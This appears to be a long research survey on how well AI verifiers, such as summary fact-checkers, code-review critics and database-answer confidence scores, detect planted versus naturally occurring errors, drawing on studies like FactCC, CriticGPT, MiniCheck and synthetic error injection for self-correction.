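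Even with this much on-policy data, the verifier missed over a third of its own generator's failures. Its error-detection rate also varied by dataset, from 52% on R2E-Gym to 77% on SWE-rebench, even though the same model made all the attempts. Hu and Chong report no results for other generators and leave mixtures of models to future work.

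## Fact-checkers for summaries, from rule-made errors to modern models

Summarization has the longest record of verifiers failing to keep up with changing errors. A summary counts as right if the source article supports everything in it, so a verifier can check it against the article without an answer key. Researchers have usually tested these fact-checkers on two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and XSum. CNN/DM summaries are several sentences long and stay close to the article's wording. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest, although that sentence often contains details found nowhere else in the article.

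### False sentences made by rule

For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues had almost no labelled errors to train on, because labels from crowdworkers proved too unreliable. They studied the mistakes that summarizers made at the time, found that most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and wrote rules to imitate them. Their program took a sentence from a CNN/DM article and swapped a name, number or pronoun for another of the same kind, or added or removed a "not". For example, it changed a sentence beginning "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday" to begin "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". For correct examples, the program used unchanged sentences and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. This produced about a million examples, half of them wrong.

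The resulting verifier, FactCC, had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences written by ten summarization systems and labelled by the researchers. The same base model scored 52% after training on a general fact-checking dataset, so training on errors modelled on those of real summarizers worked much better.

FactCC failed mostly on common-sense mistakes, which people spot easily but are hard to express as a rule. It also checked each sentence separately, so it could miss errors that depend on how a summary's sentences fit together. Some of the artificial errors were also too easy to detect. A verifier can reject "coach Bordeaux" without looking at the article, because Bordeaux is a city.

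### How real errors differ

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared the artificial errors with real ones by hand. They distinguished intrinsic errors, which garble information from the article, from extrinsic errors, which add information the article doesn't contain. In XSum summaries by BART, then a leading summarizer, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. In CNN/DM, most were intrinsic and concerned events, often because the system had merged or shortened sentences. One summary placed two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produced almost no errors about events except by swapping pronouns.

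Goyal and Durrett then trained verifiers of three designs on FactCC-style errors and on a second kind of artificial data. For the latter, they took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best attempt at rewording a summary and labelled whatever was new in it as false. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three designs:

| Training data | Artificial errors, CNN/DM | Real errors, CNN/DM | Artificial errors, XSum | Real errors, XSum |
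|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made errors | 95–96% | 72–77% | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Poor paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 96–98% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | not tested | 56% (best design) | not tested | 66–79% |

The verifiers had learned to detect the artificial errors almost perfectly, but they did little better than chance on real XSum summaries. Training on 2,000 human-labelled examples raised the best design's score from 51% to 79%, even though the artificial sets were at least 20 times as large. This suggests that the models could learn to detect real errors in XSum, and that most of the failure was due to unsuitable training data.

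The correct answers in the artificial data may also have been unsuitable. The data used XSum's reference summaries as correct examples, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of them contain errors or unsupported details. A verifier trained on them would learn to accept added information, which was BART's most common kind of error.

The verifier trained on human-labelled XSum summaries did poorly on CNN/DM, but within XSum it was no less accurate on summarizers it hadn't seen in training. Averaged over four summarizers, its accuracy was 79.7% when it had trained only on other summarizers' output, and 79.2% when the training data also included 200 summaries from the summarizer being tested. All four summarizers were trained on the same XSum data, so they probably made similar errors.

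### Three generations of summarizer

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest summaries come from systems that predate the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newest from fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the nine detectors. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article, while SummaC-Conv estimates whether passages of the article imply the summary's sentences.

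| Detector | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, old | XSum, middle | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

On CNN/DM, all nine detectors did worse on the newest systems' summaries than on the oldest systems'. Old summaries made up most of the CNN/DM data, so a detector could look much improved overall by getting better at catching mistakes that summarizers no longer made. QAFactEval ranked first on old summaries but only in the middle on the newest. On XSum, performance did not consistently decline, and several detectors did best on the newest summaries.

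Outdated training can't be the whole reason for the decline on CNN/DM. Four of the nine detectors were ChatGPT prompts, with no special training on old summarizers' errors. Their average fell from 71% to 55%, while that of the five specialised detectors fell from 74% to 64%. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to subtler errors replacing obvious ones, such as repetition.

The mix of broad error types changed less than this might suggest. Extrinsic errors stayed at about half of all errors on CNN/DM, falling slightly in newer systems, and at about 70% on XSum. If errors became harder to detect, they must have changed mostly within these broad types. Different teams also classified errors in the same summaries very differently, so a real shift between types would be hard to measure.

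The detectors missed different kinds of errors. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval caught 79% of the summaries with an invented noun phrase, but only 56% of those that garbled a noun phrase from the article and 52% of those that garbled an action or relation. On XSum, QuestEval caught only a third of the garbled noun phrases. ChatGPT, asked directly, caught 83% of those, but its balanced accuracy on XSum was between 60% and 69%, so it must also have rejected many correct summaries. About nine in ten of the summaries in this comparison came from the two older groups, so it is a poor guide to what the detectors miss in newer summaries.

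### Training data written by language models

*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that rules aimed at particular kinds of error may not prepare a verifier for the new kinds that language models make. Its developers used GPT-4 to create wrong examples by a different route, changing the evidence and leaving the claim alone. Take the invented claim that Ana founded her firm before she turned 30. The method works as follows:

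1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts. This one has a single fact.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, such as "Ana was born in 1970" and "Ana founded the firm in 1995".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains both pieces of information. Together with the claim, it forms a right example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves one piece out. If a further check finds that the fact no longer follows, the claim and this document form a wrong example.

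The last check removed 53% of the documents from step 4 because they still supported the claim. The same claim appears with both labels, so the verifier can't decide from the claim's wording alone, as it could with "coach Bordeaux". In a second method, GPT-4 summarizes part of a real news article, and the program then removes sentences from that part or pairs the summary with a different part.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, was trained on these and on 21,000 examples from an older set of human-written claims. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets that includes summaries by language models. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, and AlignScore, an earlier detector trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%.

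Without the GPT-4 data, MiniCheck's average fell by 14.8 points, but by only 6.0 points when the developers chose a suitable score threshold for each dataset. Much of the data's benefit therefore came from scores that worked with one fixed threshold across datasets, which is useful in practice but different from recognising more errors.

Later detectors use similar methods with stronger models or more complex evidence. According to *FaithLens* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck learned from 35,000 examples written with Llama-3.1-405B, while FactCG uses a graph of connected facts to generate claims that require several steps of reasoning.

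Planted errors can work well if they resemble the real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained entirely on errors planted by Qwen3-32B. When other models planted the test errors, the detectors' F1 on the basic detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. One detector also caught all 20 real errors that people had found in 1,161 reviews, though a detector that catches 90% of such errors on average would do the same about one time in eight. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection research, warns that success on artificial errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones, a problem that also affects verifiers trained on bugs planted in code.

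### Summaries by modern language models

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested old and new detectors on the same four datasets. The first contains the summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries by language models from around 2023, such as GPT-3.5, and FaithBench has summaries by ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives balanced accuracy when the detector judges a whole summary at once:

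| Detector | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

AlignScore scored 15 to 20 points lower on RAGTruth and TofuEval than on the older summaries, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher, so the errors in those two datasets were not harder for every verifier. Part of AlignScore's drop was due to the format. When another model first split the summaries into single claims, the drop shrank from 20 points to 6 on RAGTruth but was still 18 on TofuEval.

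The smaller MiniCheck is AlignScore trained further on the 14,000 GPT-4 examples, so comparing the two shows what the new data added. With summaries split into claims, the new data raised accuracy from 56% to 68% on TofuEval and from 68% to 71% on RAGTruth. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did about as well on both datasets' summaries, written by language models of that generation, as on the older summaries, although its size may have helped as much as its data.

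Much of the large new gap that *FaithBench* appears to show comes from how its summaries were chosen. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) picked articles whose summaries had divided five detectors, including GPT-4o, because they didn't want to spend experts' time on obvious cases. When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50% however good they are. Scores near 50% on *FaithBench* are therefore weak evidence of how often the detectors fail on ordinary summaries by the same models.

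The FaithBench errors can be detected too. Tamber and colleagues had o3-mini judge each summary after showing it nine others of the same article, in which people had marked the errors. Its balanced accuracy rose to 84%, from at most 69% without the marked summaries. These may help by showing the judge which passages models often get wrong. The method needs human labels for every article, so it can't check summaries of new articles.

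Progress on LLM-AggreFact, the standard benchmark, has since been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B at 77.6% on the benchmark, which by then had an eleventh dataset. On the original ten, Qwen3-32B averages 76.7%, only 1.4 points above GPT-4's average in 2024. It scored 69.1% on the CNN/DM summaries, compared with GPT-4's 66.7%, and 76.3% on XSum, compared with 76.5%. The fact-checker in *GauntletScore* (November 2026) matches the best published results on the benchmark. The paper also cites evidence that two checkers with the same accuracy can make different errors, and that a good average can hide how many unsupported claims a checker misses.

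The summaries in LLM-AggreFact are also old. Its CNN/DM and XSum portions come from BART, PEGASUS and T5, and the language models in the rest date from early 2024 or earlier. So even the newest results don't show how well fact-checkers catch the errors of current models.

### Rarer errors and uncertain labels

A detector can also seem to fall behind because errors have become rarer. In the newest group of AggreFact's test summaries, 49% of the XSum summaries are wrong, but only 10% of the CNN/DM summaries are, or about 56. Catching one more or one fewer of those 56 changes balanced accuracy by almost a point, so small differences between detectors on the CNN/DM summaries mean little.

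When errors are rare, a detector is also less useful, even if it catches the same share of them. Suppose it rejects 70% of wrong summaries and accepts 70% of right ones. If half of all summaries are wrong, 70% of its rejections are correct, but if a tenth are wrong, only 21% are. The peer-review detector in *HalluPeer* had a false positive rate of 22%, which means roughly 250 false alarms for the 20 real errors it caught.

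Human labels have become less certain too, partly because the remaining errors are less clear-cut. Even in the older data, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with different labels in two datasets. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues added two labels for borderline cases: "questionable", for statements whose status people dispute, and "benign", for additions that the article doesn't support but that are true or reasonable. Annotator agreement was 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 with borderline cases included, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as zero.

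How researchers handle these cases affects the scores. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as wrong and benign ones as right, and GPT-4o scored 56%. Tamber and colleagues excluded both kinds and used the majority label, and GPT-4o scored 63% with a similar prompt. MiniCheck, a smaller model, stayed at 55%, so uncertain labels explain only some of the low scores.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that at least 9.1% of the examples in a collection of fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Wrong labels distort a verifier's measured accuracy more when few summaries are wrong, because many of the summaries labelled wrong are then actually right. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 85% of both right and wrong summaries, and 6.6% of the labels in each group are mistaken. Its measured balanced accuracy will be 80% if half of the summaries are wrong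 and 71% if a tenth are.

In FactCC's validation data, which came from older CNN/DM systems, 14% of the examples were wrong. With that share of errors, the same verifier would score 74%, and its score would fall by about 3 points if the share dropped to 10%. If these figures are typical, rarer errors and faulty labels could explain part of the decline on CNN/DM, but not a loss of 10 points or more.

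## Planted bugs and real bugs in code review

Training on planted errors worked well for some fact-checkers and badly for others, and results with code are just as mixed. Planted bugs can be used to test a reviewer or to help train one, and each use needs its own evidence, because the bugs may be too easy to find to make a good test but still be useful for training.

### CriticGPT's training data

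McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT learns from those ratings and people overlook many bugs. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits an answer by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
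2. The contractor has an existing critic review the code three times, and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor rates four critiques of the code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with it.

The team didn't strictly enforce the rule in step 2, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The team also updated the critic twice, so later bugs had to get past a better one. The contractors wrote by hand the kind of hard-to-catch bugs that an adversarial generator is rewarded for producing.

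Planting bugs makes critiques easier to grade, because the contractor knows of at least one serious problem and can check whether each critique mentions it. With ordinary code, the contractor has to decide whether an obscure complaint is justified and whether the critique has missed something worse. Many ordinary answers also have no serious bug, so critiques of them are of little use for training the critic. Planting the bugs in ChatGPT's own answers keeps the code similar to what the critic will review later, whereas code from an existing collection of bugs might differ.

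### Results on planted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty code. The first, Human Inserted Bugs, contained planted bugs held back from training. The second, Human Detected Bugs, contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had noticed and described during ordinary rating work.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors, who didn't know who wrote each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

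People wrote better reviews of the code with natural bugs, so CriticGPT's smaller lead there doesn't prove that it was worse at finding those bugs. According to an appendix comparing the two sets, human reviews of the natural bugs were more often complete, and the natural bugs were less severe. Both differences follow from how the team chose the bugs. A natural bug entered the set only if a person had already noticed it, while contractors had tried to make the planted ones hard to find.

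Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT, which can also write critiques when asked, gives better evidence of how well the training carried over to natural bugs. CriticGPT's advantage was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned not to report many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. Without a search for the best of several critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. But ChatGPT had received more training overall, and CriticGPT made fewer unfounded complaints. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long, CriticGPT was more accurate and more thorough on natural bugs. So training on planted bugs helped with natural ones, though not equally with every type.

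CriticGPT also found errors that people had missed. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people looked again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, 6% received a similarly low rating. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

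Natural errors can still be too hard for a critic. In another experiment, the team collected pairs of right and wrong solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and asked contractors to pick the right one. An early critic's comments didn't significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

### Why natural errors trained a worse critic

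McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on rated critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 graded this comparison using the human raters' criteria. The team didn't present a human evaluation because the gap was so large.

They suspect that unreliable ratings were to blame. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, and they agreed much more when the code contained a planted bug with a description. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each rater picks the better of two critiques with probability a, independently of other raters. Two raters then agree with probability

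a² + (1 − a)².

If two raters each independently pick the better critique 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time, and the better critique wins by 80 percentage points. If each picks it only 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time, barely above chance, and the margin falls to 20 points. More ratings can compensate for the noise, but the number needed grows at least with the square of the reduction in the margin. Here the margin is a quarter as large, so the reward model would need at least 16 times as many ratings to learn the same preference.

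The ablation doesn't isolate this cause. Unmodified code also contained fewer serious bugs, and leaving out planted bugs, which supplied most of the training data, may have reduced the amount of data. Still, natural errors are useful for training only if someone can recognise them. When labels are reliable, natural errors can be the better choice, as they were for Goyal and Durrett's fact-checkers on XSum. Planting bugs is most attractive when tests can't supply the labels and expert labels are expensive.

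### A few hundred real bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) had earlier measured more directly how real bugs contribute to training. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, they trained small models to find simple mistakes in Python functions, such as the wrong variable or the wrong operator. They planted about 150,000 bugs of each kind at random places in working code. They also searched the history of public projects for real bugs that developers had fixed, and kept those of the same kinds. This gave them 626 real wrong-variable bugs and 872 real wrong-operator bugs for training.

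A detector trained on planted bugs was almost perfect on new planted bugs. When researchers replaced the test bugs with real ones, its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) fell by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs it caught) fell by 56%. Precision then dropped to 3% when they added enough bug-free functions to make bugs as rare as they are in practice.

The team then compared ways of training, always testing on real bugs at a realistic frequency. In the two-stage versions, the second stage contained a few hundred bugs among tens of thousands of bug-free functions:

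| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Planted and real bugs together | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic frequency | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic frequency | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

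The detectors in the last two rows differed only in whether the second stage used planted or real bugs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the bugs' source. Real bugs raised both precision and recall, so part of the original failure came from unfamiliarity with real bugs. But the detector trained only on real bugs never reported a wrong variable, because it had too few examples. Mixing all the data didn't work well either, because the planted bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones.

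These models were much smaller than today's, and each had to learn to find bugs almost from scratch. A modern language model has already learned a lot about code, so it may need fewer planted bugs before it can learn from real ones.

### The same hardware designs with two kinds of bug

Giving off-the-shelf reviewers planted and real bugs in the same designs can show whether the planted ones are easier to detect. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did this with digital circuits written in the hardware language Verilog. Twelve models each received a specification and one circuit module, and had to decide, without running the module, whether it was correct.

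For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, one with a real bug made by a Qwen2.5-Coder model, and one with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator or a reversed comparison. The twelve reviewers gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug, missing the real bug in 28 (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 (1.8%). They wrongly rejected about 22% of the correct modules in the run with real bugs and 21% in the run with planted bugs, but these rates were bound to be similar because both runs used the same correct modules.

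Ten of the twelve reviewers missed more real bugs than planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 9 of the 28 real misses and 4 of the 9 planted ones, but without it the miss rates would still be 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for planted ones. However, the 504 verdicts all concern the same 42 designs, so a few confusing bugs that fooled several reviewers could account for much of the difference. No single reviewer's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple comparisons.

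These miss rates are lower than those Zhou and colleagues found, where verifiers accepted most of the strongest generators' wrong answers. The hardware bugs came from an older family of generators, so they don't show how well the reviewers would catch errors from stronger generators. Some reviewers also caught bugs by rejecting most modules, correct or not. On the full set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules.

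Mahmud therefore checked whether the reviewers had rejected faulty modules for the right reason. They had named the real defect in 94% of the cases. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception. It rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset ignored the clock, contrary to the specification, but they objected to a construct that the language allows and never mentioned the reset.

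### When the test is wrong

Faulty tests at first made some real bugs look much harder to catch. A module counted as faulty if it failed a simulation, but six of the original 120 supposedly faulty modules had no logic errors. Three contained an explicit time delay, so their correct output arrived too late for the simulated clock. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation, before the circuit had settled into normal operation. All twelve reviewers rightly judged one of these modules correct.

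The six modules accounted for 5% of the supposed bugs but half of the apparent misses (59 of 118). Removing them lowered the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The faulty labels hurt good reviewers' scores the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to miss six bugs, but only one of them was real.

The errors also made one generator's bugs look unusually hard to detect. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from a fine-tuned version of the generator. Three of its ten supposed bugs were the modules with time delays. Nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the other seven. Without the audit, Mahmud might have concluded that reviewers were especially bad at catching this generator's errors.

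Planted bugs are less prone to this problem because the person or program that planted them knows what changed. But a change can still be harmless, so Mahmud also simulated the planted bugs. The comparison on 42 designs didn't include any of the six faulty cases.

### Wrong answers from a database

The gap was larger for reviewers of database queries. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system in which GPT-5.1 answers questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. A confidence score determines whether the user sees the answer. The score combines automatic checks, a judge based on GPT-5 mini, and agreement among five attempts at the question.

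Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. If an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had GPT-5.1 rewrite its answer to match the result, so that the text and the data wouldn't contradict each other. Automatic checks covered four kinds, such as a table that didn't exist or a number that appeared nowhere in the results, and the system withheld all 240 of these answers. The other four kinds depended on the judge:

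| Planted error | Withheld before planting | Withheld after planting |
|---|---|---|
| Date or year shifted by one year | 42% | 90% |
| Wrong calculation, such as an average instead of a sum | 38% | 75% |
| Reversed sorting or comparison | 33% | 75% |
| Missing rows or column | 33% | 70% |

The same score withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced by itself, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. A real error therefore made an answer only 8 percentage points more likely to be withheld, compared with an average of 41 points for an error of the four kinds in the table.

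The checks were informative when they found something. When the judge reported that an answer didn't match the question's intent, the answer was right only 32.5% of the time, compared with 72.9% overall. But the checks rarely found anything, because most real errors didn't resemble the ones they were designed to catch. Venkat and Anjali give the example of someone asking how many sites in a state store a certain chemical. The query counts the entries that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The checks find no error, because the table and column exist and the query counts the matching entries correctly.

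The exact rates depend on another model, GPT-5.4, which labelled the real answers right or wrong. A later version of this labeller was more lenient and put GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same questions at 82.6%. On a second set of questions, the score again barely separated wrong answers from right ones, and filtering by it withheld 54.8% of the wrong answers and 49.0% of the right ones.

### Real faults that were easier to find

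Real faults aren't always harder. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, gave models a data system that was producing wrong results and asked them to find the cause. They planted most of the faults but also collected real incidents from public projects. The table shows how often each model named the right cause:

| Model | Real incidents in the test | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
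| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 43% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40 | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40 | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 69% | 97% |

In the first comparison, real faults were easier for two of the three models. But each model made only 20 attempts at real faults, two for each of the ten incidents. With 40 incidents and newer models, real faults were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol and far harder for the other two.

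In the comparison with ten incidents, the real and planted faults had no type in common. Almost all the real ones were mistakes in query logic that caused no error message, while the planted ones included duplicate records, missing values and renamed columns. The results therefore reflect the type of fault at least as much as whether it was planted. The task also differs from code review because the models only had to find a fault already known to exist, so they couldn't fail by accepting a faulty system as sound.

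The planted faults varied widely in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause and inspected enough supporting evidence in every case with duplicate records, but in only 15% of the cases with missing values. A different mix of planted faults could have made the real ones look easier or harder by comparison.

### What makes a planted bug easy or hard

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compared five models as code reviewers, found the largest gap between planted and real bugs. F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test contained only real bugs. The paper describes the planted bugs as short, familiar and limited to one per code change, whereas the real bugs had none of these properties. The models also did about 15 times worse on large code changes, so bugs planted in small changes would be easier to find for that reason alone.

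Where a bug occurs probably matters more than its size. A variable replaced at random often looks out of place, whereas a programmer's mistake had to look plausible enough to get into the project. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug stands out because it alters one visible symbol, while a language model's bug is surrounded by plausible-looking code that the model wrote. But the real bugs that He and colleagues collected were equally small edits, and detectors trained on planted bugs still missed most of them.

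Even single-symbol changes weren't equally easy to catch. Across all 50 hardware designs with planted bugs, reviewers missed 5% of the changes that swapped the two outcomes of a condition and less than 1% of the others. Swapping the outcomes leaves two sensible pieces of code in the wrong order, so a reviewer has to work out when each should apply. A hand-planted bug in the same benchmark made eight bits of a register copy themselves instead of shifting. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted the code and stated that the register held the last nine inputs, which is what the correct code would have done.

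A bug is also hard to find when the reviewer can't see the evidence for it. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, four of the five models found none of the bugs that made programs slow, and the fifth found 4.5%. Whether a query is too slow depends on how much data it handles and how the rest of the program uses it, and a code change usually shows neither. A program could plant such a bug with a small edit, but a reviewer who saw only the edited lines would probably miss it.

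Developers can make planted bugs harder to find by discarding those that a critic catches easily, as OpenAI's contractors did. This removes obvious bugs but doesn't add the kinds that nobody thinks to plant, which CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead, because the subtle bugs a model plants may be closer to the mistakes it makes when trying to write correct code.

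## Planted arithmetic mistakes and a model's own mistakes

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that training on planted errors transferred badly to natural ones, even though many of the planted errors matched the natural ones digit for digit. The poor transfer was therefore probably not just a result of planting the wrong kind of error.

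Wu and colleagues studied self-correction, in which the same model is both generator and verifier. Partway through a solution, the model has to detect that the step it just wrote is wrong and then write the right one. Reasoning models learn to do this during reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary supervised training on planted mistakes could teach it with less.

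### Planting errors in worked solutions

The models had two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which there is always a cell with only one possible number. A program can write a perfect step-by-step solution to either. To plant an error, the program replaces one step with three:

1. a wrong version of the step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 (the right sum is 96,252);
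2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake";
3. the right version of the step.

Training rewarded the model for predicting the second and third of these but not the planted error itself. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four errors in random places, and the rest had none.

Wu and colleagues designed the errors after studying the mistakes that trained models made. In multiplication problems, half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, and the others changed one or two digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half were invalid moves and half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

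The team used versions of Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on clean solutions and another on the mixture. For the test, they cut a solution off right after its first wrong step and had the mixture-trained copy continue. They counted the error as noticed if the copy immediately announced a mistake, and as repaired if the next step was right. The wrong step came either from the planting program or from the copy trained on clean solutions, so even the "natural" errors were not the tested copy's own.

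### Noticing and repairing

On multiplication, Qwen2.5 noticed every planted error and 78% of the natural ones. It repaired 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In most other cases, the gap in noticing was much larger. Gemma-3 noticed 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones on multiplication, while Qwen2.5 noticed 94% and 8% on Sudoku. Giving more weight in training to announcing and repairing mistakes made little difference for Qwen2.5. Sampling the answers more randomly didn't close the gap either. These rates don't include false alarms, because the team didn't penalise a model for announcing a mistake after a correct step.

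Training on planted errors raised final-answer accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not improve gemma-3. Qwen2.5 had little room to improve on multiplication because it already solved 92% of the problems after clean training, but Llama-3.2 solved only 2%, so it had much more room.

Models sometimes announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues say this happened almost every time a model noticed an error without repairing it, but their figures for Qwen2.5 on multiplication suggest it happened less often. Of every 100 natural errors, the model noticed but failed to repair 38, and it repeated about 15 (25% of all the errors it failed to repair).

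### How closely the planted errors matched

To compare the two kinds of error, the team collected 100 multiplication solutions in which the clean-trained copy had made a calculation mistake. They cut each solution off just before the mistake, had the planting program write 10,000 wrong versions of the next step, and looked for the copy's exact mistake among them. They found it in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99% for gemma-3 and 96% for Llama-3.2.

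That alone is a fairly weak test, since a mistake with a probability of 1 in 3,000 would also turn up 96% of the time. The frequencies are stronger evidence. The program gave the exact natural mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen2.5's solutions and 30% of gemma-3's. With the program's settings, almost no mistake except a wrong carry can be that likely, so most of Qwen2.5's natural mistakes were probably wrong carries. Qwen2.5 had practised correcting those more than any other addition mistake.

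A change in the mix of error types can't explain Qwen2.5's results. Qwen2.5 failed to repair 1% of planted errors. Suppose all these failures were on the exact mistakes that models make naturally. A mistake that accounts for at least 15% of the planted errors at a given point would then go unrepaired at most 1/15 of the time, or about 7%. Such mistakes make up 70% of natural errors. Even if Qwen2.5 repaired none of the other 30%, it would still repair 0.7 × 0.93, or about 65%, of all natural errors, but it repaired only 40%.

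This calculation assumes that the model repairs planted errors equally well at every point in a solution. If the types of error match and the repair rate still falls sharply, that assumption is the first thing to doubt.

The case is weaker for the other models. gemma-3's natural errors matched the planted ones less closely, and it missed 17% of the planted errors to begin with. The team didn't measure coverage for Sudoku, so the wrong types of error may be part of the problem there. Models that practised only on invalid moves didn't learn to correct errors at all.

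### Why the same error is harder to catch

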